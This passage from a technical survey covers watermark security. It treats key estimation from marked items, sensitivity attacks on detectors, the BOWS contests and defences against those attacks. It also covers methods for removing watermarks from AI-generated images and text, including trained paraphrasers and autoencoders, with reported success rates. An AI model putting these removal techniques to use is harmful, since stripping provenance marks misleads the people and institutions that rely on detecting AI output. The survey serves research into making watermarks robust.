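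Real pictures also make the attack harder because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the direction in which pictures vary most may have nothing to do with the watermark. *Bayesian Watermark Attacks* (Shterev and Dunson, 2012) reports that earlier algorithms, including Cayre and colleagues', did not perform well on real hosts for this reason. Its method estimates the correlations between pixels together with the watermark. The paper studies an embedder that divides a picture into blocks and encodes each bit by either adding a fixed pattern to a block or leaving the block unchanged. The attacker knows neither the pattern nor which blocks contain it.

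Shterev and Dunson tested their method on artificial hosts, using 4,096 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and a pattern with a thousandth of the host's power. The method produced a good estimate of the pattern, and its faster version took less than a minute. They also report accurate estimates on real images. Designers often repeat a pattern from block to block so that the mark survives cropping and other geometric changes. But a picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 4,096 of these blocks, so repeating the pattern can let an attacker learn the key from a single picture.

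### Why an approximate key is enough

An estimate with a cosine of 0.71 is 45 degrees away from the true carrier. A cipher key with a comparable error would be useless, but a watermark detector has to recognise marks that compression and noise have damaged, and this tolerance also lets it work with an inaccurate key. The table shows how useful the averaged estimates would be in the 10,000-sample example, at the usual false-positive rate of one in a million.

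| Marked items averaged | Cosine with the true carrier | Marked items detected using the estimate | Change per sample needed to remove a typical mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 4% | 1.7 |
| 70 | 0.64 | 95% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 99% | 0.74 |
| 900 | 0.95 | more than 99.99% | 0.55 |

The corresponding change was about 0.53 with the exact carrier and 18.5 with random noise, so an attacker with just ten marked items does about ten times better than one who adds random noise. Going from 100 items to 900 brings only a modest further gain.

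Bas and Furon use this tolerance to define a key length that is comparable to a cipher's. An *equivalent key* for reading detects at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the items marked with the true key. If $P$ is the probability that an attacker's guess is an equivalent key, the *effective key length* in bits is

$$\ell = -\log_2 P$$

so an attacker would need on the order of $2^\ell$ guesses. For a detector with a double cone, Bas and Furon look for the largest angle $\theta$ by which they can tilt the key and still detect a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the marked items. For an attacker who has no marked items to learn from, $P$ then follows from the formula for the detector's false-positive rate, with this angle in place of the cone's half-angle.

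With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the detector in the 10,000-sample example accepts a key about 50 degrees from the true one. The formula gives an effective key length of roughly 3,800 bits, which is too long to guess, but an attacker can compute an acceptable key from about 70 marked items.

Bas and Furon applied their method to the version of Broken Arrows used in the BOWS-2 contest, with 10,000 marked images. They found an effective key length of about 35 bits for one cone, which means a random guess has about one chance in 34 billion of succeeding. Guessing equivalent directions for all 30 cones would take more than 1,050 bits. But the contest software generated the whole key from a 128-bit seed, which an attacker could guess instead, so they put the effective key length at 128 bits, still too long for any contestant to have found the key by random guessing.

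In simulations with 128 dimensions, the attacker had up to 14 marked items and used their principal component as the guess for the key. The effective key length fell steeply. Contestants in the third episode of BOWS-2 had used a similar method on Broken Arrows.

The effective key length also depends on where the embedder places marked items inside the cone. Items near the axis stay inside the cone when the key tilts further, so more keys are equivalent. They also vary less around the axis, which makes the axis easier to estimate. Comesaña and colleagues' rule leaves items farther from the axis than Broken Arrows does, and therefore gave a longer effective key. It also withstands random noise better, so the designer didn't have to choose between robustness and security in this comparison.

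Very strong embedding weakens security under either rule. If it places every marked item on the axis, any key whose own cone contains that axis is equivalent to the true key. The probability that a random key works then equals the false-positive rate. At a rate of one in a million, the effective key length would be only 20 bits, however long the host is.

### Natural Watermarking

One way to protect the carriers is to embed the message without changing the statistics that the attacker relies on. *Natural Watermarking* describes a spread-spectrum scheme designed to do this using the host's accidental correlation with each carrier. The embedder leaves the correlation alone if its sign matches the message bit, and otherwise reverses the sign but keeps the magnitude. When the hosts are Gaussian and the message bits random, the correlations have the same bell-shaped distribution as before. PCA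 finds no direction with extra variation, and independent component analysis finds no cube, so marked items alone don't reveal the carriers.

This protection makes the mark weak. In the 10,000-sample example, the accidental correlation typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, compared with 1 for the additive mark. Noise as strong as the host's own variation would make the detector misread about a quarter of the bits. With the additive mark, the same noise would make it misread fewer than one bit in a trillion. The embedder can't strengthen the mark by using larger correlations, because they would change the distribution.

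Cayre and Bas later proposed four security classes for attackers who see only marked items. In an *insecure* scheme, the distribution of marked items differs from key to key, so an attacker with enough marked items can identify the key. Under *key-security*, a group of keys produces the same distribution, so the attacker can identify the group but not the key. Under *subspace-security*, all keys produce the same distribution, which hides even the subspace that contains the carriers. Under *stego-security*, marked items also have the same distribution as unmarked ones, so nobody without the key can tell that a collection is marked. Ordinary additive spread spectrum is insecure, while Natural Watermarking reaches stego-security if its assumptions about the hosts hold.

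*Natural Watermarking* also presents a more robust version, which enlarges all the correlations by the same factor to make the bits easier to read. The marked items then vary more inside the secret subspace than outside it, so PCA can find the subspace. The items form a round Gaussian cloud within it, with no corners to show where the carriers lie, so the scheme keeps key-security but loses the two stronger kinds of security. Key-security prevents an attacker from reading messages but not from removing the watermark, since Doerr and Dugelay's attack needs only the subspace.

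The stronger classes depend on a message that varies from item to item, so they aren't available to a watermark that only signals its presence. If two keys of such a scheme produced the same distribution of marked items, each key's detector would fire as often on items marked with the other key as on items marked with its own, so the keys would be equivalent. And if marked items had the same distribution as unmarked ones even to someone who knows the key, the key holder couldn't detect the mark. A presence-only mark with a fixed key must therefore leak something useful to an attacker with unlimited marked items and computing power. Its designer can only make the attack require an impractical number of items or amount of computation.

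### Changing the key

Designers can also change the carrier from item to item, so that an attacker can't find it by averaging. Doerr and Dugelay suggest altering each watermark using a *signature*, a short summary of the picture that only someone with the key can compute. The detector recomputes the signature and reverses the alteration. To the attacker, the watermarks appear scattered over the whole space of possible images. But the signature has to survive the same compression and noise as the mark, because a detector that computes the wrong signature will look for the wrong carrier. Doerr and Dugelay also consider choosing the watermark to suit each host from a very large set. This makes the subspace too large to estimate in practice, but the detector then has to search that set efficiently.

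*Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for three-dimensional scenes, varies the watermark's layout according to the owner's claim, a string of text. It treats the embedding algorithm as public and uses three secret keys. The first converts the claim into the message bits, the second uses the claim to shuffle the places where the mark goes, and the third generates the spreading pattern for each bit. An attacker who simply averages items with different claims therefore mixes their layouts together, but items with the same claim still share a layout. The detector also has to know which claim to test.

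A detector without such a label has to try every key the embedder might have used, which makes it less robust. Suppose the embedder in the 10,000-sample example has 1,000 keys and marks ten items with each. Even an attacker who could sort the items by key would get estimates with a cosine of only 0.30. But the detector has to perform 1,000 tests per item. To keep the overall false-positive rate at one in a million, each test's rate can be at most one in a billion, which raises the threshold from 4.75 to 6 standard deviations. Under noise as strong as the host's variation, the detector then misses about 14% of marked items, compared with about 1% with a single key.

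### A fixed code in 2026

New research still uses fixed keys. In *SpreadMark*, published in August 2026, Song, Cao and colleagues combined spread spectrum with a neural image watermark. They had measured nine existing schemes and found that each message bit affected only a small part of the image, which they suspected made the bits easy to erase. SpreadMark instead gives each of its 30 bits a pseudo-random pattern that covers the entire image. A neural network suppresses the picture's content, and the detector correlates the result with each pattern. A second network reads the bits without the patterns, as a fallback for cropped or otherwise misaligned images.

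Song and colleagues tested SpreadMark on images of 128 by 128 pixels at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected every marked image after JPEG compression, added noise, and an attack that simplifies the image's features to suppress the mark. After an image-generating model had redrawn the images, SpreadMark detected 77% of those from the COCO collection, more than any of the nine other schemes. On redrawn images from a second collection, DIV2K, it detected 60%, while an older scheme, StegaStamp, detected 66%. Blurring cut detection on COCO to 12%, and cropping cut it to 24%. Redrawing erased nearly all the marks when the images were 256 pixels wide. SpreadMark changed a typical pixel by about eight brightness levels, more than five of the nine other schemes and less than the remaining four.

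They also prove, for an idealised version of the detector, that spreading each bit over more pixels forces an attacker to make a larger overall change. The proof assumes that this change is statistically independent of the secret patterns. That is reasonable for noise generated without using the image, but a marked image already gives an attacker some information about the patterns. An attacker who estimates the patterns from many images violates the assumption completely.

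SpreadMark fixes its patterns during training and uses them for every image. Song and colleagues assume that the patterns stay secret and say they did not test whether an attacker could estimate them. They ran no known-message attacks, did not compare several marked images and did not try to recover the key. They warn that with dense spreading, each marked image exposes more of the code than it would with a concentrated mark. They call the number of images an attacker would need "the open question", and they consider changing the patterns and using several keys at once the most important directions for further work.

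## What the detector's answers reveal

An attacker with only one marked picture can't average several, but may still be able to remove the watermark by submitting pictures to the detector, even if the detector outputs only yes or no. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz introduced this *sensitivity attack* in 1997.

### One bit per query

A small change to a marked picture normally doesn't affect the detector's answer, because the score is well above the threshold. The attacker therefore starts by damaging the picture until its score is just above the threshold. In the 10,000-sample example, a typical marked item scores 1 and the threshold is 0.475. Fading the item toward flat grey lowers the score steadily, and each query halves the range of fading in which the answer could change. After about ten queries, the attacker has an item that scores less than 0.001 above the threshold.

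At that point, a single sample can decide the answer. Adding $\delta$ to sample $i$ changes the score to

$$T' = T + \frac{\delta\,w_i}{n}$$

Adding $\delta = 10$ to sample $i$ moves the score by 0.001, up if the carrier's entry $w_i$ is $+1$ and down if it is $-1$. If the detector no longer detects the mark, the entry is $-1$. The attacker then undoes the change and tries the next sample, and after 10,000 queries knows the whole carrier.

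No method can recover the exact carrier with far fewer queries. The carrier's 10,000 random signs contain 10,000 bits, and Westfeld (2009) points out in *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* that each query reveals at most one bit about the watermark. But an approximation is often good enough. If an attacker stops after $m$ queries and sets the remaining entries to zero, the estimate has a cosine of $\sqrt{m/n}$ with the true carrier. That is 0.32 after 1,000 queries, slightly better than averaging ten marked items, and 0.71 after 5,000, as good as averaging 100.

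The attack takes so little work because the linear correlation detector has a flat boundary. The direction that lowers the correlation fastest is the same everywhere, so what the attacker learns from one picture applies to every other picture marked with the same key. The normalised detector's boundary is a cone, but it curves so little at this scale that the same procedure works.

*Asymmetric* schemes, which use different keys for embedding and detection, can raise the cost. Some of them compute a weighted sum of products of pairs of samples:

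$$T = \sum_{i \le j} a_{ij}\, y_i\, y_j$$

This formula has $n(n+1)/2$ weights, about 50 million in the example, so reconstructing the detector takes on the order of $n^2$ queries instead of $n$. But an attacker who only wants to remove the watermark from one picture needs just the direction in which the score falls fastest from that picture, which is only $n$ numbers.

### The blind Newton attack

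In 2006 Pedro Comesaña, Luis Pérez-Freire and Fernando Pérez-González published the *blind Newton sensitivity attack*, which looks for such a direction without knowing the detector's formula. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) describes the attack step by step.

The attacker picks a random change to the picture, scales it until the detector just fails to find the mark, and records its size. The attacker then alters one component slightly, rescales the change to the point where the detector again just fails, and checks whether the change is now larger or smaller. Repeating this for every component shows which adjustments would shrink the change. The attacker makes them all together and can repeat the procedure from the new change.

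Newton's method also uses second derivatives, but those take too much computation for a whole picture. Comesaña and Pérez-González replaced them with a constant, which turns the procedure into ordinary gradient descent.

The number of queries is still proportional to the number of samples, but each component requires a new search for the boundary. With the settings given, each search takes several dozen queries, so one pass over a 512-by-512-pixel picture takes roughly ten million. The attacker can make fewer queries by testing only some components, and can divide the work among several copies of the detector.

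### BOWS

In December 2005 the European research network ECRYPT put a detector online for a contest called BOWS ("Break Our Watermarking System"). Contestants had to remove the watermark from three greyscale pictures of 512 by 512 pixels while keeping the PSNR of each above 30 decibels, which allows a typical change of about eight brightness levels. The organisers kept the watermarking method secret for the first three months.

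The mark was extremely robust. In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, Westfeld (2006) had to add noise with a standard deviation of about 30 brightness levels to remove it, which badly degraded the pictures. The detector still found the mark in pictures darkened to about 1% of their brightness, which left only three or four shades of grey. Nobody met the contest's requirements in the first six weeks.

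Scott Craver's team at Binghamton University won this phase with an average of 39.22 decibels, a typical change of just under three brightness levels. The team inferred the method from the kinds of damage the mark survived. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) describes how they submitted pictures so badly damaged that only a particular kind of detector could still recognise them. One picture at about 4 decibels still triggered the detector, which suggested that the method worked on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. By deleting different frequencies from the blocks, they narrowed the mark's location to 12 of the 64 frequency coefficients in each block, or 49,152 numbers per picture. The detector was also sensitive to isolated spikes, and in one picture, multiplying four of those numbers by 3.55 removed the mark.

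The team needed only dozens of queries to identify the method, because they could guess which designs a watermarking engineer would use. They later developed an automatic procedure for detectors with a cone-shaped region. It repeatedly adds small random vectors to an item, keeping each one only if the detector still detects the watermark. Eventually the item no longer resembles a picture and runs along the surface of the cone. Two items produced by separate runs share almost nothing except their components along the cone's axis, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the cone's half-angle.

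In a test, Craver and his colleagues could estimate the threshold of a 500-dimensional detector with about 1,000 queries. The detector's false-positive rate was around $2 \times 10^{-33}$, too low to measure by submitting unmarked pictures and waiting for a false alarm. For realistic detectors, they found that the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, as it does in the sensitivity attack.

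On 15 March 2006 the organisers published the method, a design by Matt Miller, Gwenaël Doërr and Ingemar Cox, and opened a second three-month phase. Westfeld won it with a sensitivity attack that averaged 58.07 decibels. The attack left about 95% of the pixels unchanged and changed none by more than four brightness levels. The typical change was about a third of a brightness level, nearly a hundred times smaller than the noise he had needed. He used about 100,000 queries per picture, about two for each of the 49,152 numbers that could carry the mark.

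The contest doesn't establish that publishing the method caused the improvement from 39 to 58 decibels. Westfeld thought he could have reached the same quality without the paper, though it saved him some dead ends. The organisers also changed the query limit during the contest, from 40 a day per internet address at the start to 5,000 in January and 3,000 by the end of March.

Comesaña and Pérez-González provide better evidence that the method's secrecy mattered little. They stayed out of the competition because one of them sat on its steering committee, but they attacked the same three pictures. They first guessed the key by running a publicly available version of the decoder with one key after another until all three pictures gave the same message. After nine days on a shared computer, key number 7168 produced "BOWS*" from all three.

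This gave them a copy of the detector that they could query without limit. They then ran the blind Newton attack as if they knew nothing about the method, and a single pass reached between 56.3 and 58.2 decibels. Testing only 4,096 of the 262,144 pixels exceeded 40 decibels on every picture, better than the winning average from the first phase. The blind attack did slightly better than their simple attack with the key, which embedded a different message and reached between 53.5 and 56.9 decibels.

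However, the blind attack left each picture barely outside the detection region, and a standard noise-reduction filter made the mark detectable again in all three. A reviewer had noticed this after copying the pictures from the paper's PDF. An attacker who wanted the mark to stay undetectable after ordinary processing would have to move each picture farther outside that region and accept more distortion.

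### BOWS-2

ECRYPT held the second contest from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. This time contestants attacked Broken Arrows in three episodes, each with a different kind of access.

In the first episode, the organisers allowed only 30 queries a day from each internet address. The mark proved very robust under this limit. Westfeld developed an automated attack that used regression to restore pictures close to their unmarked state. The attack exploited a weakness in the embedding that a later version of Broken Arrows corrected.

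For the second episode, the organisers removed the daily limit. They had prepared for sensitivity attacks. *Broken Arrows* describes how Furon and Bas sculpted and randomised the shape of the detection regions as a security measure. Westfeld (2009) got around these countermeasures and used the detector's answers to measure how sensitive the detector was to different changes.

In the third episode, contestants received many pictures marked with the same key and estimated the secret directions from them. *Two key estimation techniques for the broken arrows watermarking scheme* (Bas and Westfeld, 2009) describes two ways to do this.

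BOWS-2 comes close to a controlled comparison of threat models because it used the same watermark throughout. When attackers had few queries, the main weakness was in how the mark changed the picture. Unlimited queries let them learn from the detector's answers, and attackers who had many marked pictures no longer needed the detector. The comparison is imperfect because the episodes ran one after another, so contestants in the later ones had more time to study the scheme and learn from earlier attacks.

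### Defences

The simplest defence is to limit queries, but the limit has to be very low. Comesaña and Pérez-González report that one BOWS contestant, John Earl, reached 35 to 38 decibels with slightly more than 1,500 queries. He saved queries by concentrating on changes that viewers are less likely to notice. Even at the original limit of 40 a day, 1,500 queries take less than six weeks. At 3,000 a day, Westfeld's 100,000 queries for one picture take about a month. Limits per internet address also do little against an attacker who controls several addresses.

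A detector can instead answer at random when the score is near the threshold. Suppose it tosses a coin whenever the score falls within a band 0.2 wide. A single answer from inside the band then carries no information about the carrier, but an attacker can still find the band's edges by repeating queries. If the attacker submits the same item ten times and the detector never reports a watermark, the score is almost certainly below the band, since ten coin tosses would all give that answer only once in 1,024 tries. The attacker can therefore use the lower edge in place of the threshold, with about ten times as many queries. *On the combination of randomized thresholds and non-parametric boundaries* (2014) identifies this as the weakness of randomised detectors.

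Random answers also make the detector less reliable for its owner. With noise as strong as the host's variation, the detector in the example missed about 1% of marked items at a threshold of 0.672. Answering yes or no with equal probability for scores from 0.672 to 0.872 raises the miss rate to nearly 10%.

The first BOWS detector may have had some protection of this kind by accident. In his first sensitivity attack, Westfeld tested 4,096 coefficients and found 308 that removed the mark whether he raised or lowered them. That shouldn't happen with a fixed flat boundary, and he suspected that the method's decoder was effectively randomising the boundary. He got around this by starting from a picture whose mark he had already removed by changing a few coefficients. He then added other coefficients one at a time, preparing each test so that a successful change would also improve the picture's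 quality.

Another approach is to make the boundary irregular. Mansour and Tewfik (2002), in *Secure detection of public watermarks with fractal decision boundaries*, proposed a fractal boundary, which they said an attacker could not estimate even with unlimited access to the detector. But such a detector still gives reliable answers, so an attacker can use them to find a small change that removes the mark from one picture without knowing the shape of the whole boundary.

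The 2014 paper combined an irregular boundary with random answers and tested the combination against the blind Newton attack and an earlier sensitivity attack by Kalker. The combination resisted both attacks better than an irregular boundary alone, but only about as well as random answers alone. Unlike random answers alone, it also prevented attacks on the edge of the random band.

The owner can also watch for queries that suggest a sensitivity attack. These attacks repeatedly submit items near the boundary, where ordinary items rarely fall. In the example, fewer than one unprocessed item in a million scores within 0.005 of the threshold, whether or not it carries a mark. A series of queries this close to the threshold would be strong evidence of an attack.

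An attacker can avoid that pattern by running most of the attack on a substitute detector. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, Quiring and Rieck (2018) trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures marked by Broken Arrows from unmarked ones. Its accuracy was about 87% on one test collection and 75% on another. They then altered marked pictures until the network classified them as unmarked with high confidence. They used the real detector only to check the result, and altered a picture further if the detector still found the mark.

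This removed the mark from all 225 pictures Quiring and Rieck selected from each collection, at averages of 38.8 and 35.6 decibels, which they call comparable to results reported from BOWS-2. But the training required 13,050 pictures marked with the same key, so the attack reduces the need for suspicious queries only for someone who already has a large collection, or enough access to a detector to label one. They also used pictures of only 128 by 128 pixels and excluded those with weak marks.

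### Detectors for AI-generated images

Companies have published little about which of these defences they used in 2025 and 2026 to protect detectors of AI-image watermarks. Whether outsiders can query the detector depends on the service. *The Efficacy of Transfer-based No-box Attacks on Image Watermarking* (2024) argues that it can be unrealistic to assume attackers have access to the detector. But AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offered a public service for checking the watermark in images from its Titan model. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Attack on AWS Bedrock's Titan* that this watermark was vulnerable to attack.

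If a company offers public checks, the watermark's design affects how much a query limit helps. In Gesny and Giboulot's 2,000-query test, Broken Arrows held up much better than the two neural marks, so a limit of that size would have protected it better. But 2,000 queries is only about one for every 30 of the 60,492 coefficients that carry the mark in their version of Broken Arrows. In the first BOWS contest, Westfeld used about two queries per coefficient.

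A company that releases its detector for download can't limit or monitor queries. Meta released the detector for Watermark Anything, a neural system with no secret key that hides a 32-bit message in an image. In *Neural Watermarking*, Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues used the released embedder to mark 500 images of random colours with the same message, then averaged their frequency content. The average showed distinct peaks from a nearly periodic pattern. When they subtracted this pattern from ordinary marked images, the detector recognised only 25% of them, and the average quality stayed above 35 decibels. They got the pattern from the public embedder, so they didn't need to search for the detector's boundary one query at a time.

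## Removal that does not depend on the key

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker learns the key, or something close to it, from marked items or from the detector's answers. The owner can defeat these attacks by switching to a new key. But a new key does not help if the attacker finds a change that weakens the mark under any key.

Random noise is the crudest key-independent change, and in the 10,000-sample example it had to be strong enough to spoil a photograph. Replacing detail can work better. Suppose the samples describe a fine texture such as grass, and someone replaces each one with a fresh sample from the same distribution. The new texture is unrelated to any carrier, so the detector fires no more often than on unmarked pictures. Each sample changes by about 14, many times the strength of the mark, but a viewer may not notice because one patch of grass looks much like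 another. A change of that size gives a low PSNR whether or not it is visible.

Quiring and Rieck's experiment on Broken Arrows included one attack that depends on the key and one that does not. The first used a neural network. To find out what it had learned, they marked its unmarked test pictures with a different key. The network still classified them as unmarked with the same accuracy, so it had learned to recognise the pattern of one key, and a new key would have made it useless. The second attack used a median filter, a standard noise-reduction tool that uses nothing about the key, which they strengthened until the detector no longer found the mark. The filter also removed every mark, but it destroyed substantial detail. On the two pictures they print, image quality was 34.3 and 30.4 decibels after the filter, and 36.0 and 36.1 after the network attack.

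### Rehearsing on images

An attacker who knows the method can look for a key-independent change by practising on a surrogate key. Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. The attacker adjusts the settings $\theta$ of an image-altering program $A$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{k'}\big[\,p(A_\theta(x),k') + Q(A_\theta(x),x)\,\big]$$

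where $x$ is a picture marked with a surrogate key $k'$ and $Q$ measures how similar the picture looks before and after. The detector's p-value, $p$, is the probability that an unmarked picture would match the hidden message this well by chance, so a high value means that the detector sees no mark. The average runs over all the keys the owner might have drawn, but Lukas and colleagues found that practising on one was enough.

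A surrogate carrier would not be enough to remove a plain spread-spectrum watermark. Two random carriers in the 10,000-sample example have a cosine of about 0.01, so subtracting 0.53 times a surrogate carrier would change the true score by about 0.005. The attacker needs to lower it by 0.525. If an attack tuned to one key works on another, the two keys must have something in common, such as the kind of detail that carries the mark.

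Lukas and colleagues tested five watermarks in an experiment where the provider used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the attacker had only the weaker version 1.1, with no access to the provider's detector. DWT and DWT-SVD alter wavelet coefficients, RivaGAN and WDM use trained networks, and Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings into the random noise the generator starts from. Ordinary processing such as blurring and cropping was ineffective at removing them. After the best attack on each watermark, detectors with a false-positive rate of 1% detected the watermark in between 0.8% and 6.3% of the marked pictures. The attacked pictures scored between 0.03 and 0.08 on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visible difference on which identical pictures score 0. Preparing an attack took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

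Lukas and colleagues tried two attacks. The first added small calculated noise, which defeated Tree-Ring with changes of at most two brightness levels but failed against RivaGAN and WDM even with changes of up to ten. They think these two schemes randomise their keys well enough that an attacker learns little from a single surrogate. The second attack passed each picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, after training it to keep the picture's appearance and remove the mark. One pass defeated all five schemes. Without that training, the autoencoder defeated only DWT.

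Lukas and colleagues call it a "design flaw" that one surrogate key sufficed, since the key then seems to matter little. That explains the noise results well. The autoencoder results suggest a further problem, because the autoencoder defeated RivaGAN and WDM despite their better randomised keys. A more random key won't help if every key hides its mark in detail that a network can rebuild differently.

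In these tests, the attacker knew the method and had a generator related to the provider's. The tests also used a simplified version of WDM, because the full version requires training a generator from scratch. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024) describes a variant that develops the change using several surrogate decoders at once, because a change that works against all of them will probably work against one the attacker has never seen.

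### Rehearsing on text

A common text watermark uses the key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, and makes the model choose green tokens slightly more often. The detector counts the green tokens. If someone rewords the text without knowing which tokens are green, the count falls towards the number expected by chance, whatever the key is. It falls less when more of the original wording survives.

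Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, trained small open models to reword text well enough to defeat the detector. The attacker had no marked text from the provider and no access to its detector. Instead, the models learned from paraphrases of text marked with surrogate keys, sorted by whether they had lost the mark and kept their quality. Preparing the attack cost less than $10 and took under seven hours of processor time. Aremu's group later used surrogate keys to test the activation watermark.

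Diaa and colleagues attacked four watermarks, with detectors set to a false-positive rate of 1%. On text from a 13-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter paraphraser evaded detection at least 96.6% of the time when it had trained on the same watermark, and at least 94.3% of the time when it had trained on a different one. The attack therefore depended little on the watermarking method, and it did not depend on the owner's key. They suggest that the attack transfers between watermarks because all four schemes mark individual tokens.

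Against one of the four watermarks on a 70-billion-parameter model, the 7-billion-parameter paraphraser evaded detection 61.8% of the time without the training, and the trained versions did so between 90.9% and 97.6% of the time. Swapping words or inserting synonyms worked less than 20% of the time. Another language model rated the trained versions' text slightly above paraphrases by the much larger GPT-3.5, at around 0.85 to 0.84. Diaa and colleagues warn that such ratings are noisy and may not match human judgement. They also did not test program code or question answering, where a small change in wording can matter more.

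Later work on text has mixed results. *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2025) shows a news passage whose detection score fell from 6.03 standard deviations above chance to 0.83 after a rewrite that kept its meaning. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that ready-made rewriting tools removed SynthID, Google's watermark, from at most 14% of samples. But it counted a removal as successful only if the score fell below 0.5, and unmarked text averaged 0.501, so roughly half of all ordinary text would also have failed the test. Diaa and colleagues report that their additional tests, which included SynthID, gave results consistent with their main ones.

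### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no design could stop all such attacks. They call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and *weak* if it only has to survive a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible for generative models under certain conditions, even when the detector's key is secret.

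The attacker in the proof only needs an unmarked response that is as good as the watermarked one. A student, for example, could replace a watermarked essay with any unmarked essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase. The attacker needs a *quality judge*, which rates a response $y$ to a prompt, and a *source of small changes*, which proposes a variation on $y$ that has some probability $\varepsilon_{\text{pert}}$ above zero of being at least as good. The attacker proposes a change, keeps it if the judge rates the result at least as high, and repeats. This produces a random walk through the set of good responses.

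The remaining premise is *mixing*. The walk must be able to get from any good response to any other, and must not cycle in a fixed rhythm. A long enough walk then forgets where it started, and its end point follows a distribution that depends only on the judge and the source of changes. The key influenced nothing except the starting point, so the final response is independent of the key. The detector fires on such a response no more often than its false-positive rate $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$ allows. If $\varepsilon_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the walk still is from its long-run distribution, the attack succeeds with probability at least about

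$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{dist}})$$

after a number of proposals proportional to $t/\varepsilon_{\text{pert}}$, where $t$ is the number of steps the walk needs to mix. The main theorem promises only half of this success rate, because it assumes mixing only among responses of at least median quality. With a false-positive rate of 10%, for example, it guarantees success about 45% of the time.

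The theorem puts no practical limit on $t$. The standard bound is

$$t = O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-g}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dist}}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the long-run probability of the rarest response and $g$, a number between 0 and 1 that comes from the table of all step probabilities, is close to 1 when the walk mixes slowly. Nobody can compute $g$ for essays, because there are far too many possible essays.

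Zhang and colleagues give general arguments for the premises. Checking a response should be no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could serve as the judge. Good variations must exist wherever a watermark does, because a prompt with only one right answer can't have a watermarked response. They also expect progress in AI to favour the attacker. In a thought experiment, a user adds arbitrary conditions to a prompt until only one good answer satisfies them all. A model capable enough to find that answer could not watermark it, because there would be no other good answer to choose.

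Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on text from a 7-billion-parameter model, using a weaker model to replace short spans of words. Average detection scores for three watermarks fell from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations above chance to 0.7–1.6. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the attacked ones. The weaker model's own articles lost to the watermarked ones in all 40 comparisons, so the attacker could not just have used that model to write the text. But the highest average after the attack, 1.63, was just below the detection threshold of 1.645, which suggests that the detector still flagged nearly half of those texts. The researchers describe the attack as general rather than efficient.

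### Testing the premises

The most detailed reply came from Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, ran the walk from one, and asked a language model which one the result had come from. If the walk had mixed, the model would have been right about half the time. With help from stronger models on the hard cases, it was right in all 4,555 tests, even after 1,000 single-word changes.

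This undermines the theorem's guarantee for walks of practical length, but it doesn't show that the mark survives. Mixing is sufficient for removal, but an attacker may succeed without it, because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses its subject or the order of its arguments.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that the walk can reach every good response. A good *Star Wars* story and a good *Lord of the Rings* story may have no chain of good stories between them, because the mixtures along the way would be muddled. Here too the attacker needs less than the premise requires, because an unmarked version of the same story is enough.

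Their evidence against the quality judge is harder to answer. People compared 795 altered texts with the originals, and the best automatic judge agreed only moderately with their verdicts, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 77%. An attack uses the judge at every step, so the errors accumulate. In their own attacks on three watermarks, 26% of texts lost the mark on average. Human reviewers found that quality had dropped in most of the successful cases they examined, which reduced the estimated success rate to about 10%. In the most effective pairing of watermark and attack, the attack still succeeded 49% of the time after this correction.

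In the human review, ten volunteers looked at no more than 20 texts per combination. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could also raise the success rates. Their results, compared with those of Diaa and colleagues, suggest that a random walk removes text marks poorly, while a trained paraphraser can remove them in a single step. But Diaa and colleagues relied mainly on automatic judges to measure quality, so how much their attack degrades the text remains uncertain.

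*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that the quality judge can't exist in general for program code. The obstacle is the halting problem: no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop, and deciding whether an altered program still does its job faces the same limit. An attacker can avoid this difficulty by making only changes that preserve a program's behaviour by design. The paper's main result is that obfuscation, which rewrites code in this way to make it hard to read, breaks a common family of code watermarks.

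### Image marks that leak nothing

The pseudorandom-code (PRC) watermark separates the two failures of a key. Its designers built it so that nobody without the key can efficiently tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, even with a large collection, so averaging and similar methods have no usable signal. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) ran several removal attacks on it. (Ateniese also co-wrote *Watermarks in the Sand*.) They tested whether each attack removed the mark, kept the picture within an LPIPS distance of 0.35, and escaped a forensic detector they had trained to recognise that attack's output. The table gives the number of pictures, out of 150 per attack, that met each condition.

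| Attack | Mark removed | Close to the original | Escaped forensic detection | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker (direct optimisation of the image) | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ (guided regeneration) | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker (adding noise, then removing it) | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA (altering the generator's inferred starting noise) | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk from *Watermarks in the Sand* | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

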